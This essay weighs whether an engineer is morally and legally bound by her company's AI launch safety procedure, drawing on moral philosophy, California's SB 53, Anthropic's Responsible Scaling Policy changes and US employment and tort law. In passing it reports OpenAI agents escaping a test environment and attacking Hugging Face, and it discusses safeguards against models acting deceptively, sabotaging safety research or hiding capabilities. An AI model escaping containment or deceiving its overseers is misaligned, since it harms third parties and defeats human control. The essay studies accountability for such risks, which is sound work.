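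According to an article for teachers by Women in Parenthesis (2021), Foot later rejected her earlier comparison between morality and etiquette, and treated morality as a feature of the kind of creatures we are. That view may give the indifferent engineer more reason to follow moral requirements than to follow the rules of a club. But it adds no reason to follow a launch procedure unless something moral already supports following it.

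### What the rule changes

In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, David Enoch asks the more general question of how anyone can give anyone else a reason. One way is to point out a reason that was there all along, as when a friend reminds you that a public quarrel would poison the atmosphere in your department. Another is to change the facts. A grocer who raises the price of milk gives you a reason to buy less of it, but only because you already had a reason to save money. Enoch says that she has triggered this reason. Requests seem different, because if Enoch asks you to read a mediocre draft on a topic that doesn't interest you, you now seem to have a reason to read it just because he asked.

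A company rule is supposed to work like the request. The company wants the engineer to withhold approval because the procedure requires it, and not only because she has noticed a danger or fears for her job. To see whether this is possible, let $p$ be "the company forbids early approval", let $q$ be "the engineer withholds approval", and let $R$ mean that she has a reason to make something true. There are then two claims to separate:

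$$\text{wide scope: } R(p \rightarrow q) \qquad\qquad \text{narrow scope: } p \rightarrow R(q)$$

The wide-scope claim is that the employee has a standing reason to withhold approval if the company forbids it. The narrow-scope claim is only that if the company forbids it, she has a reason to withhold it. Enoch accepts that the narrow claim doesn't entail the wide one, but something has to explain why the company's prohibition gives her a reason when a stranger's would not. Following Mark Schroeder, he considers two explanations. One is that she has a standing reason of the wide-scope kind. The other is that her having a reason consists in the company's having issued the prohibition, just as divine command theorists think that being under an obligation consists in God's having commanded something. Enoch finds it incredible that his own requests could have that status, and a software company's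 launch procedure seems no more likely to have it. He concludes that even a request works by triggering a reason the hearer already had, though in a special way, because the speaker intends the hearer to recognise and act on his intention to give a reason.

Intending an order to give someone a reason to act is not enough to give them a general reason to obey. Enoch borrows the example of a brutal dictator's son who orders you to do something. If you refuse, his father will punish innocent people. You now have a reason to do as the boy says, and he meant to give you one, but it comes from your standing reason to protect the innocent, not from any general reason to obey him. An engineer who withholds approval only because she would otherwise lose her job is treating the company in much the same way.

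Enoch's account is sometimes useful to a sceptic, but it is not sceptical about promises or roles. It requires a standing reason and leaves open what that reason is. He suggests reading Joseph Raz's theory of authority as an account of which such reasons people have. The engineer may have a standing reason to keep her promises, which the rule then triggers. Enoch rejects the inference from "she has a legal reason", or a chess reason, to "she has a reason". He compares it to inferring that you have a friend because you have an imaginary friend, even though an imaginary friend is in a way a kind of friend.

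The procedure would still make a difference if her only relevant standing reasons were to avoid endangering people and to avoid deceiving them. Because of the procedure, executives and other teams take her approval to mean that every required test is complete. If she signs without the last test, she misleads them, and they may skip checks they would otherwise have made. That gives her a moral reason to refuse, even if she is right that the test would have found no problems. This reason doesn't depend on what she signed on her first day.

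Suppose instead that she signs with a note across the top saying "one test incomplete, partial results attached". Everyone who relies on her approval reads the note, and the people responsible for the release can still stop it. She has deceived nobody, and if those people are competent, she has added little or no danger. If she has still done something wrong, the wrong must come from her promise, her role or her commitment to the team. People's reactions to this version are a fair test of whether they believe in a further duty. It is plausible that she has let the company down a little, since it asked her to refuse and she signed with a note instead, but not that she has done anything as serious as hiding the gap would have been.

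Some philosophers reject the triggering account and think that requests and promises create reasons directly, with no standing reason behind them. If they are right, an employer's instructions might also create reasons directly. But they would still have to explain why an employer's instructions can do this when those of the dictator's son can't. The likely answers are again that the employee agreed to follow her employer's instructions, that her job involves following them, or that she and her colleagues are committed to following them.

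### No single "ought"

David Copp, Evan Tiffany and Baker deny that a single "ought" settles conflicts between morality, self-interest and every other standard. They therefore doubt the question "What ought the engineer to do, all things considered?" Suppose the launch procedure and morality both require her to refuse to sign, but her own interest requires her to sign because she will lose her job if she refuses. On their view, beyond what each standard requires, there is no further fact about what she simply ought to do.

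Foot had a similar doubt. She wrote that she had never found anyone who could explain the "free floating and unsubscripted" use of "ought" in "One ought to be moral". The sentence is trivial if "ought" means "morally ought", and it may be false if it means "ought, in one's own interest". A critic of the sceptics could reply that the engineer has to do something on launch day and wants to know which consideration should take priority. The sceptics can answer that she must decide but doesn't need a standard above all the others to do so. Any such standard would have to rank morality against self-interest, and one could then ask what made that ranking correct.

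A defender of the single "ought" may object that this misses the point, because she wants to decide *correctly*, not just to stop deliberating. Neither side has a decisive argument, but the dispute matters less for safety rules than one might fear. Even if there is no "ought" above morality and self-interest, there can still be an answer to what the engineer morally ought to do once she has weighed her promise, the danger and everything else that matters morally. The sceptics' view matters most where doing the right thing would ruin her, because they deny that there is any further sense in which she ought to accept the ruin.

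The table compares the views on three rules. The sound rule is the ban on approval before the tests are complete, as in the original example. The pointless rule requires staff to save reports in a folder nobody opens. The harmful rule is the same ban in the hospital case, where following it would let the attacks continue.

| View | Sound rule | Pointless rule | Harmful rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Duty to the company, if she really gave the assurance | Weak duty, if she gave any assurance about it | The promise still counts, but the danger to patients outweighs it |
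| Role, on Hardimon's definition | Moral duty, because the rule serves the function of her job | Probably no duty | Unclear, since the purpose of her job may favour breaking the rule |
| Role, on Simmons's view | Duty, if she accepted the job and its terms | Weak duty, if she accepted it | Any duty she accepted can lose |
| Gilbert on joint commitment | Obligation to her colleagues, perhaps not a moral one | The same kind of obligation | The obligation remains, and she may be right to violate it |
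| Foot's early view | A reason if she cares about people's safety or about good faith | No reason from the rule as such | Concern for the patients is a reason to break it |
| Enoch on triggering | Triggers reasons not to endanger or deceive people, and perhaps to keep her word | Triggers nothing, unless she promised or someone relies on the folder | May trigger a reason to comply, but the reason to protect patients is stronger |
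| Copp, Tiffany and Baker | The procedure and morality agree, and her own interest may not | The procedure requires it, and morality may be indifferent | The procedure and morality conflict, and no further "ought" settles it |

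## Does the law make these rules binding, and on whom?

It is hard to say how much moral force the engineer's launch procedure gets from her promise, her job or her colleagues, but its legal force is easier to establish. A large AI developer in California now breaks the law if it violates its own safety framework, but an engineer who approves a release too early does not break that law herself. Her legal duties come mostly from general employment law, which applies to pointless rules as well as sound ones.

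### A law that holds companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires a "large frontier developer" to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

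The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside testers, and the protection of model weights (the numbers a thief would need to run the model). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

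California's SB 53 sets the topics that companies' safety rules must cover but lets the companies decide what the rules say. It doesn't fix a threshold or specify a test that a model must pass. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That defence is reasonable, but this approach lets a company limit its legal exposure by promising less, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "must" when drafting the rules.

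Under SB 53, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). According to the National Law Review, the act gives private parties no right to sue for noncompliance. A person injured by a model therefore can't use it to claim damages, and an employee can't use it to make her company run a test.

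SB 53 places both the duty to comply and the penalty on the developer. Kodama and Chen (2026) likewise describe the framework as binding on the developer in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, METR's guide for staff at AI companies. In Broome's terms, SB 53 adds a requirement to the company's set but not to the engineer's. If the framework requires the unfinished test and she approves the release anyway, the company may have broken the law through her action, but the state can fine only the company.

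SB 53 does affect staff indirectly. One of the ten topics a company's framework must cover is internal governance to make sure the framework is carried out. A company could hardly do that without assigning jobs to particular people, though the company chooses the people and the jobs. The act itself deals with individual employees mainly to protect those who report dangers.

### Which of Anthropic's documents is the framework?

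Both Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy could fit the description. The compliance framework covers the subjects SB 53 requires, including cyberattacks, loss of control, model weight security and incident response.

The voluntary policy makes some promises that SB 53 does not require, such as those about an independent trust's approval and about delay when no competitor is close.

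It is harder to say whether SB 53 makes those promises binding anyway. Anthropic can argue that the act requires it to comply with one framework and that it has published one for that purpose. But SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that definition fairly well. The definition doesn't let a developer choose which of its documents count, so the attorney general could argue that Anthropic has to comply with both documents.

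Anthropic's reading is probably better. Otherwise, any written promise that went beyond the legal minimum would become a legal duty, and many developers would stop writing such promises. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

Even on Anthropic's reading, the voluntary policy has some legal effect. SB 53 separately forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. If the executives skipped the trust's approval and then published a report implying that they had obtained it, the report would probably violate SB 53, even if skipping the approval did not violate the compliance framework.

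### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute over the duty to comply began about a month after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, which meant OpenAI was in effect treating it as capable of facilitating significant cyber harm. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused the company of breaking the framework.

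The accusation concerned a clause on misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The clause requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cyber capability from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it had not needed them. It read the clause as applying only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

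OpenAI's defence requires it to be right about both the clause and the model. If the clause covers every model with high cyber capability, this model's autonomy is irrelevant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected OpenAI's reading of the clause, saying the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the model must also lack long-range autonomy, which the company said it had no definitive way to measure. It relied on tests it considered reasonable proxies and on the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

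Even if the clause is ambiguous, that may not excuse OpenAI. SB 53 has a good-faith exception for statements but not for the duty to comply. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project's reading. They are also reluctant to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI, though it is harder to sympathise with a defendant that wrote the rule.

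The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. This seems right, and it would have taken the company little effort. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the potential violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. In his view, a company basically has to choose a safety plan, be honest about it and follow it.

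OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding or penalty appears to have followed. So an OpenAI employee who agreed with the Midas Project in February had no official ruling to show her manager, and she still seems to have none.

### The hack that SB 53 missed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Most kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke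 it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

According to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the attack also fell outside the law's enforcement rules. But a developer violates SB 53 by breaking its own framework, even if it has no incident to report, so that account is incomplete if OpenAI's framework contained promises about securing its tests.

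California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and said in the announcement that AI companies have "a moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models do not carry out cyberattacks (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The first page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because California courts allow plaintiffs to treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

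Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. The alleged violations serve as evidence of deception. A company that had made no promises to the public would be harder to sue for deception, though Bonta could still argue that its testing endangered the public.

He wants the court to order secure testing environments and monitoring, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Each penalty would be far below SB 53's ceiling, but the total would depend on how the court counted violations. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI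 answered that he was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet tested the allegations.

The complaint names two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It also lists a hundred unnamed "Does", placeholders that California plaintiffs routinely include in case they need to add defendants later. So far, the state has not named any engineer or executive.

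### New York, Illinois, Brussels and Washington

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, though it requires more detailed frameworks and gives companies 72 hours to report incidents instead of 15 days. Illinois has also enacted SB 315, which the American Enterprise Institute groups with the other two laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

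European law gives companies less freedom to set their own standards. The AI Act sets safety requirements for companies that deploy a model in the EU after training it with at least $10^{25}$ operations, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. A code of practice explains how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined and must show compliance another way. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

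The code sets testing standards that SB 53 lacks. Signatories should engage independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is similarly safe to earlier ones, and should give them enough time before release, with at least twenty business days recommended. Signatories also commit to keeping their risk staff independent and letting employees challenge decisions about risk. These commitments would help the engineer if her company had signed the code, but they would still be the company's obligations.

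The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no comparable enforcement. Leaders from OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed the accord, which CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes as a set of voluntary standards, including a promise of "robust internal controls". Breaking that promise would not in itself violate any law, but a company that told customers it was keeping the promise when it wasn't might face a claim of deception like Bonta's.

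Congress can override state AI laws, a power known as pre-emption. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety legislation, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

The next attempt at federal pre-emption may leave stricter state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which covers events to 1 December, cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it pre-empts only less strict state laws. Her Republican co-author has not agreed. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which improves the bill's prospects, though Trump could veto it.

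California may also extend its own law. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, and in November the state recommended legislation with safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### The duty to follow lawful instructions

The engineer does have a legal duty to follow the launch procedure, but it comes from her employment. American law treats an employee as an agent, someone who acts on behalf of another person or organisation (the principal) and under its control. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the rules of agency in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which isn't law but which courts often rely on. Under section 8.09, an agent must comply with all lawful instructions from the principal, and from people the principal designates, about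 what she does on its behalf. California's Labor Code also requires an employee to substantially comply with her employer's directions, unless that would be impossible or unlawful or would impose new and unreasonable burdens on her.

The launch procedure and her manager's request are both such instructions, and she can't follow both. Section 8.09 also requires an agent to act only within her actual authority, which depends on what she reasonably believes the principal wants her to do. If the procedure lets only the head of safety waive tests, she can't reasonably believe that the company wants her to act on her manager's waiver, so she should treat the procedure as the company's instruction. If the company has given her manager the power to waive tests, his waiver probably changes her legal duty, at least where no statute requires the test.

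If the unfinished test is part of the framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow, obeying her manager's instruction would put the company in breach of the law, and she has a good argument that the instruction is unlawful. The argument fails if the test appears only in a voluntary policy that the attorney general cannot enforce.

An employee's legal duty as an agent comes close to a requirement that binds only within the project. She owes it to the company, not the public, the company can release her from it, and she can end it by resigning. It covers both the rule about saving reports in a folder nobody opens and the rule about biological weapons. As Enoch observed, a legal reason isn't automatically a reason, so someone who doubts that the folder rule gives the employee any moral reason to comply can still doubt it even if a court would recognise the duty.

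### Can the company fire her for following the rule?

An employee who disobeys a safety rule is much more likely to lose her job than to face a lawsuit from her employer. But in most of the United States, an employer doesn't have to show that an employee broke a rule before dismissing her. Under at-will employment, either side can end the relationship at any time, for any reason the law doesn't forbid. An AI developer can dismiss the engineer for approving the release early. It can also dismiss her for refusing to approve it, unless an exception applies. (Google DeepMind's staff in London work under British law, which gives most established employees a right not to be unfairly dismissed.)

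One exception covers promises in employee handbooks. In 1978, about a month after Richard Woolley, an engineer at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, submitted a report on piping problems in a company building, his superiors told him that a senior manager had lost confidence in him. They asked him to resign and fired him when he refused. He argued that the company's personnel manual promised dismissal only for good cause. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that such a promise could bind the employer unless the manual contained a clear and prominent disclaimer. The court thought it unfair for an employer to lead staff to believe that it has made promises in a manual and then go back on them.

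The leading California case is less favorable to employees. John Guz had worked at the engineering company Bechtel for more than twenty years when it eliminated his unit and let him go. In *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000), the California Supreme Court accepted that a company's written policies can create enforceable terms, and that a disclaimer does not always prevent this. But it found that Bechtel's written policies left the company free to eliminate his unit. The court also held that Guz's long service and good reviews did not by themselves amount to a promise of job security, and that he couldn't use the duty of good faith, which is implied in every contract, to add protections his contract lacked.

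These cases bear on Anthropic's promise not to retaliate against staff who report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy or refuse to take part in them. The promise is specific, written and made to an identifiable group, so it is much more likely to be enforceable than a vague assurance that the company values candour. A dismissed engineer would still have to overcome any disclaimer in the policy and any at-will terms in her contract. If she won, the court would be enforcing the company's promise to her, which would not mean that she had a contractual duty to obey every safety rule the company wrote.

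Another exception protects employees whose dismissal violates public policy. Gordon Tameny said that the oil company Atlantic Richfield had fired him for refusing to take part in an illegal scheme to fix petrol prices. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed him to sue for wrongful discharge even though he was an at-will employee, because an employer can't fire someone for refusing to break the law.

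A company's safety rule is not public policy just because it concerns safety. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), a quality inspector said that Ralee, an aircraft parts maker, had fired him after he repeatedly complained within the company, but not outside it, that it was shipping parts that had failed inspection. The California Supreme Court let his claim proceed on the basis of federal aircraft safety regulations, not Ralee's own inspection standards. It also held that an employee who reasonably suspects his employer of breaking the law need not prove that it did.

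SB 53 could give the engineer the kind of legal claim that the aviation regulations gave Green. If her company fired her for refusing to violate its legally required framework, she could point to a statute that makes compliance mandatory and was meant to protect the public. If the test came only from a voluntary policy, her claim would be much weaker. The law could therefore protect her refusal at one company but not at another, even if the test mattered equally at both, because only the first had put the test in its required framework.

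An engineer who thinks a release is dangerous but can't identify a rule against it has an even harder case. Grace Pierce, a doctor at Ortho Pharmaceutical, objected to developing a liquid medicine for infants, children and elderly people because it contained a large amount of saccharin, which some researchers suspected of causing cancer. She lost her place on the project and resigned. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that employees can sue if their dismissal violates a clear mandate of public policy, and accepted that a professional code of ethics might sometimes express such a mandate. But it ruled against Pierce because it thought that the Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid the research, that doctors could reasonably disagree about saccharin, and that a company could not operate if each researcher could decide which drugs it developed based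 on personal judgment.

The court also considered that Ortho could not test the drug on people until the federal drug regulator had reviewed it. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its safety report before or when it releases the model, but not to wait for anyone's review or approval. A court that followed *Pierce* could give somewhat more weight to an AI engineer's refusal, because fewer people outside the company could catch her employer's mistake. She would still need a source of public policy other than her own conviction, and AI engineers have no equivalent of a doctor's licence and oath.

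### If someone gets hurt

Suppose the engineer approves the model early, it helps someone cause an epidemic, and a survivor sues the company for negligence. The survivor must show, among other things, that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure contributed to the harm. In many courts, it is not enough to show the jury the launch procedure and point out that the company broke its own rule.

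In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle at an Indiana store. Her lawyers introduced the store's rules on spills, and the judge told the jury that it could treat them as evidence of what Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because ordinary care is what a reasonable person would do in the circumstances, whatever the defendant believes. A company may choose to be more careful than the law requires, and if courts then held it to that higher standard, it would have a reason to write less demanding rules or none at all.

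The Texas Supreme Court reached a similar result in *FFE Transportation Services v. Fulgham* (2004). A driver was hurt when a trailer with loose, rusty bolts broke away from his truck. He relied partly on the transport company's trailer inspection policy. The court held that the policy alone did not establish what a reasonably prudent operator would have done. Because inspecting that part of a trailer was a specialised matter, he needed an expert to tell the jury how such operators do it.

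The Indiana court's worry about incentives applies strongly to AI developers. Their voluntary promises go beyond the law in several places, and a developer that expected to pay damages for breaking any of them might remove the most cautious ones first. But a company that can ignore its own rules without legal consequences has little reason to take them seriously. Courts have mostly compromised by allowing internal rules as evidence of whether a company met the standard of care, but not as the standard itself.

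The survivor could use the launch procedure as evidence that the company knew a model might assist with biological weapons, which would make it harder for the company to claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger. The procedure also suggests that the company considered the test feasible. California courts have been fairly open to such evidence. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the state's supreme court held that a jury should have seen a police department's rules on how fast officers may drive in emergencies, as evidence of what due care required.

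An internal rule is more persuasive when other companies have adopted the same one. Most of the frameworks METR examined have conditions for holding back a release, and an expert could use this to argue that reasonable developers don't release a model before they know whether their safeguards are adequate. The company could still be liable even if its competitors were just as careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not equipping them with working radios, although few tugs had them, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

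SB 53 might help the survivor get around *Wright*. In California, a court can presume negligence if the defendant violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, and the statute was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of harm. A developer that breaks its framework violates SB 53, so its own rule could become the standard of care. The developer would answer that the legislature let only the attorney general enforce the law and wanted transparency, not lawsuits. No court seems to have decided the question.

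Under any of these theories, the survivor would still have trouble proving causation. If the unfinished test would have found nothing, the company's failure to finish it did not contribute to the epidemic, no matter how clearly the company broke the rule.

The survivor could also sue the engineer. An employee is generally liable for her own negligence even when she was doing her job, although plaintiffs usually prefer to sue the employer, which is also liable and has more money. A court would again ask whether she took reasonable care, and the launch procedure would be evidence. California's Labor Code requires an employer to cover losses that an employee incurs by obeying its directions, even unlawful ones, unless she believed at the time that they were unlawful. If an engineer signs because her manager told her to, but believes that her signature puts the company in breach of SB 53, she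 could lose this right.

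## Does the duty survive when the company rewrites or waives the rule?

Suppose the company takes the unfinished test off its list of required tests three days before the launch. The engineer can now approve the release without breaking any rule. It is still an open question whether the company was entitled to change the list, and whether she should approve. Both answers depend partly on whether the rule was only an instruction to staff or also a promise to someone. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because the company has published every version and its staff have argued about the changes in public.

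### How the commitment to pause ended

Version 1.0 of the policy, published in September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Anthropic said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It wrote in a footnote that catastrophic risks from other companies' models would not make such risks acceptable in its own. Anthropic expected to revise the policy, but mostly in small steps. It could imagine loosening it substantially in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments.

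The second version, from October 2024, had a wider exception, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

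In February 2026, Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned some stricter ones it had planned, such as security against theft by foreign states, into industry-wide recommendations. As GovAI explains, the company used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if its rivals had none. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

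The company mainly argues that the risk from AI depends on what every leading developer does, so if the most careful one stopped alone, less careful ones would take the lead and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some companies close behind would see a unilateral pause as an opportunity. He also thinks the old rule distorted the company's judgment by putting staff under pressure to find that a model hadn't crossed a high threshold, since declaring that it had would have forced a very costly pause.

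*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the change, also attributes it to thresholds that turned out to be ambiguous. The company's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial didn't settle how high it was.

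GovAI's reviewers worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They also noted that a pause would have credibly signaled that the company took the danger seriously. Karnofsky expects that outsiders would mostly have seen a pause as a false alarm because the evidence was so unclear. On balance, the reviewers preferred an honest withdrawal to a commitment that Anthropic would not keep. Mowshowitz agreed that it was better to announce the change early, but still thought the company had broken promises people relied on.

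### The insiders in the footnote

An earlier change attracted less argument but is harder to defend. Anthropic's "ASL-3" security standard protects a model's weights from theft. On 14 May 2025, days before first applying the standard to a model, Anthropic amended a footnote on which attackers it was meant to stop. Until then, the only insiders the standard had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working under a state's control. The amendment, which Anthropic called a minor revision, excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them.

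Karnofsky recalls that staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that even technically skilled colleagues with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the company was aiming lower. So the amendment may have settled a real ambiguity, but it did so in favour of the easier reading, just before the company had to meet the standard.

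The amendment covered every model under the standard, but its timing makes it look much like a waiver for one model. Under version 1.0, the board had to approve any update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the new text had to appear in the document before it took effect. An executive who waived a requirement for one model without following this process would have broken the policy, however senior he was, and the requirement would have remained in force.

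### Who can release the company?

If a safety rule is only an instruction, the company can withdraw it, just as a manager who has asked for a weekly report can stop asking for it. A promise is different, because only the person who received it can release the person who made it.

Version 1.0 reads like a promise to the public. Anthropic called it a "public commitment" and hoped that governments and other developers would build on it. But nobody can release a company from such a promise on behalf of the whole public. A legislature comes closest, and California's lets developers revise the frameworks that SB 53 requires. That determines what the state will enforce, but it hardly releases Anthropic from a promise it made two years before the law took effect.

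Anthropic's best defence is that it promised only to follow whatever version of its rules was in force and to change them through the stated process. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic quoted by Mowshowitz, objects that nobody has committed to anything if they can change the commitment whenever they like. That seems too strong. A company that must obey its policy until it publicly replaces it is less free than one with no policy, since it can't quietly ignore a rule when it becomes inconvenient.

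Still, people who read version 1.0 had reason to expect more than a fair procedure. Anthropic had told them that changes would mostly be small and had described the sort of emergency that might justify a large one, which did not include competition from other AI companies. The 2024 version covered competition better, so someone who first relied on the policy in 2025 has a weaker complaint. But Anthropic wrote that wider exception itself, and adding an exception and later using it does not by itself release a company from its earlier promise.

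If Anthropic did break a promise, it may still have been right to do so, provided the collective-action argument is sound. On Ross's view, though, it would probably owe an apology. Several of the critics take much the same view. Habryka, for example, thinks Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy and that people should hold it accountable for having made the promise.

### People who took the job because of the rule

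Employees may have a stronger complaint than the public, because some of them gave something up. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter says that people relied on the commitment to pause when making career decisions. Someone who appears to be Karnofsky replies that this is probably partly true, but that people have given few specifics about who promised what to whom.

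Some evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that people joined partly because of its safety practices. Drake Thomas, an employee quoted by Mowshowitz, says that the policy "definitely played some role" in recruiting people worried about safety, though he thinks that talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities mattered more. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. A company that recruits this way can't easily say that nobody was supposed to count on those practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates cite such practices because they want to seem a good fit. Those candidates would have a weaker complaint if the company dropped the practice, but this wouldn't weaken the complaint of anyone who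 was sincere.

If a researcher turned down a better-paid job because Anthropic had committed to pause, her colleagues can't waive her claim for her, even by a large majority. Anthropic owed her an accurate account of how firm the commitment was, and early warning when that changed. It probably doesn't owe her a pause now against its own judgment of what is safe. According to Thomas, staff could see early discussion of a similar scheme in January 2025 and had wide access to drafts close to version 3.0 for at least three months before he wrote. A candidate who accepted an offer in January 2026 after reading the published policy would have known none of this, and could fairly feel misled.

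### An engineer and the old rule

The company's duty to keep its word does not pass automatically to its engineers. The engineer in the launch example gave her word only to her employer. If the person with authority over the list removes the test, and everyone who relies on her approval knows it, her promise no longer requires her to refuse, and she deceives nobody by approving.

The answer could be different under Gilbert's theory, because an executive's memo doesn't end the launch team's joint commitment unless the team had agreed that it would. But in most companies, the team has probably accepted that someone else decides which tests are required.

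Dropping a required safety test does not change how dangerous the model is. If the company dropped the test because a better one had replaced it, an employee has little reason to refuse to proceed without it. If the company dropped it because the project was late, nobody has learned anything new about the model, and her duty not to endanger people may still require her to refuse. But she now has to justify her refusal with facts about the danger, whereas the old rule let her refuse even when the partial results looked harmless.

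If the company drops a rule requiring a safety test, an employee can still finish the test if her job leaves her the time and access, and report what she finds. She can also tell her manager that she won't give her approval without it, and let the company decide whether to give the task to someone else. But she shouldn't pretend that the old rule is still in force, or stall the paperwork until the launch date passes. Even if the company owes the public the test, that doesn't give her the authority to enforce the obligation in secret.

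Rewriting the rule may reduce an employee's protection. Anthropic's protection for staff who refuse to violate its policy presumably applies to the current version, so someone who refuses because an action would have violated last year's version might not be covered.

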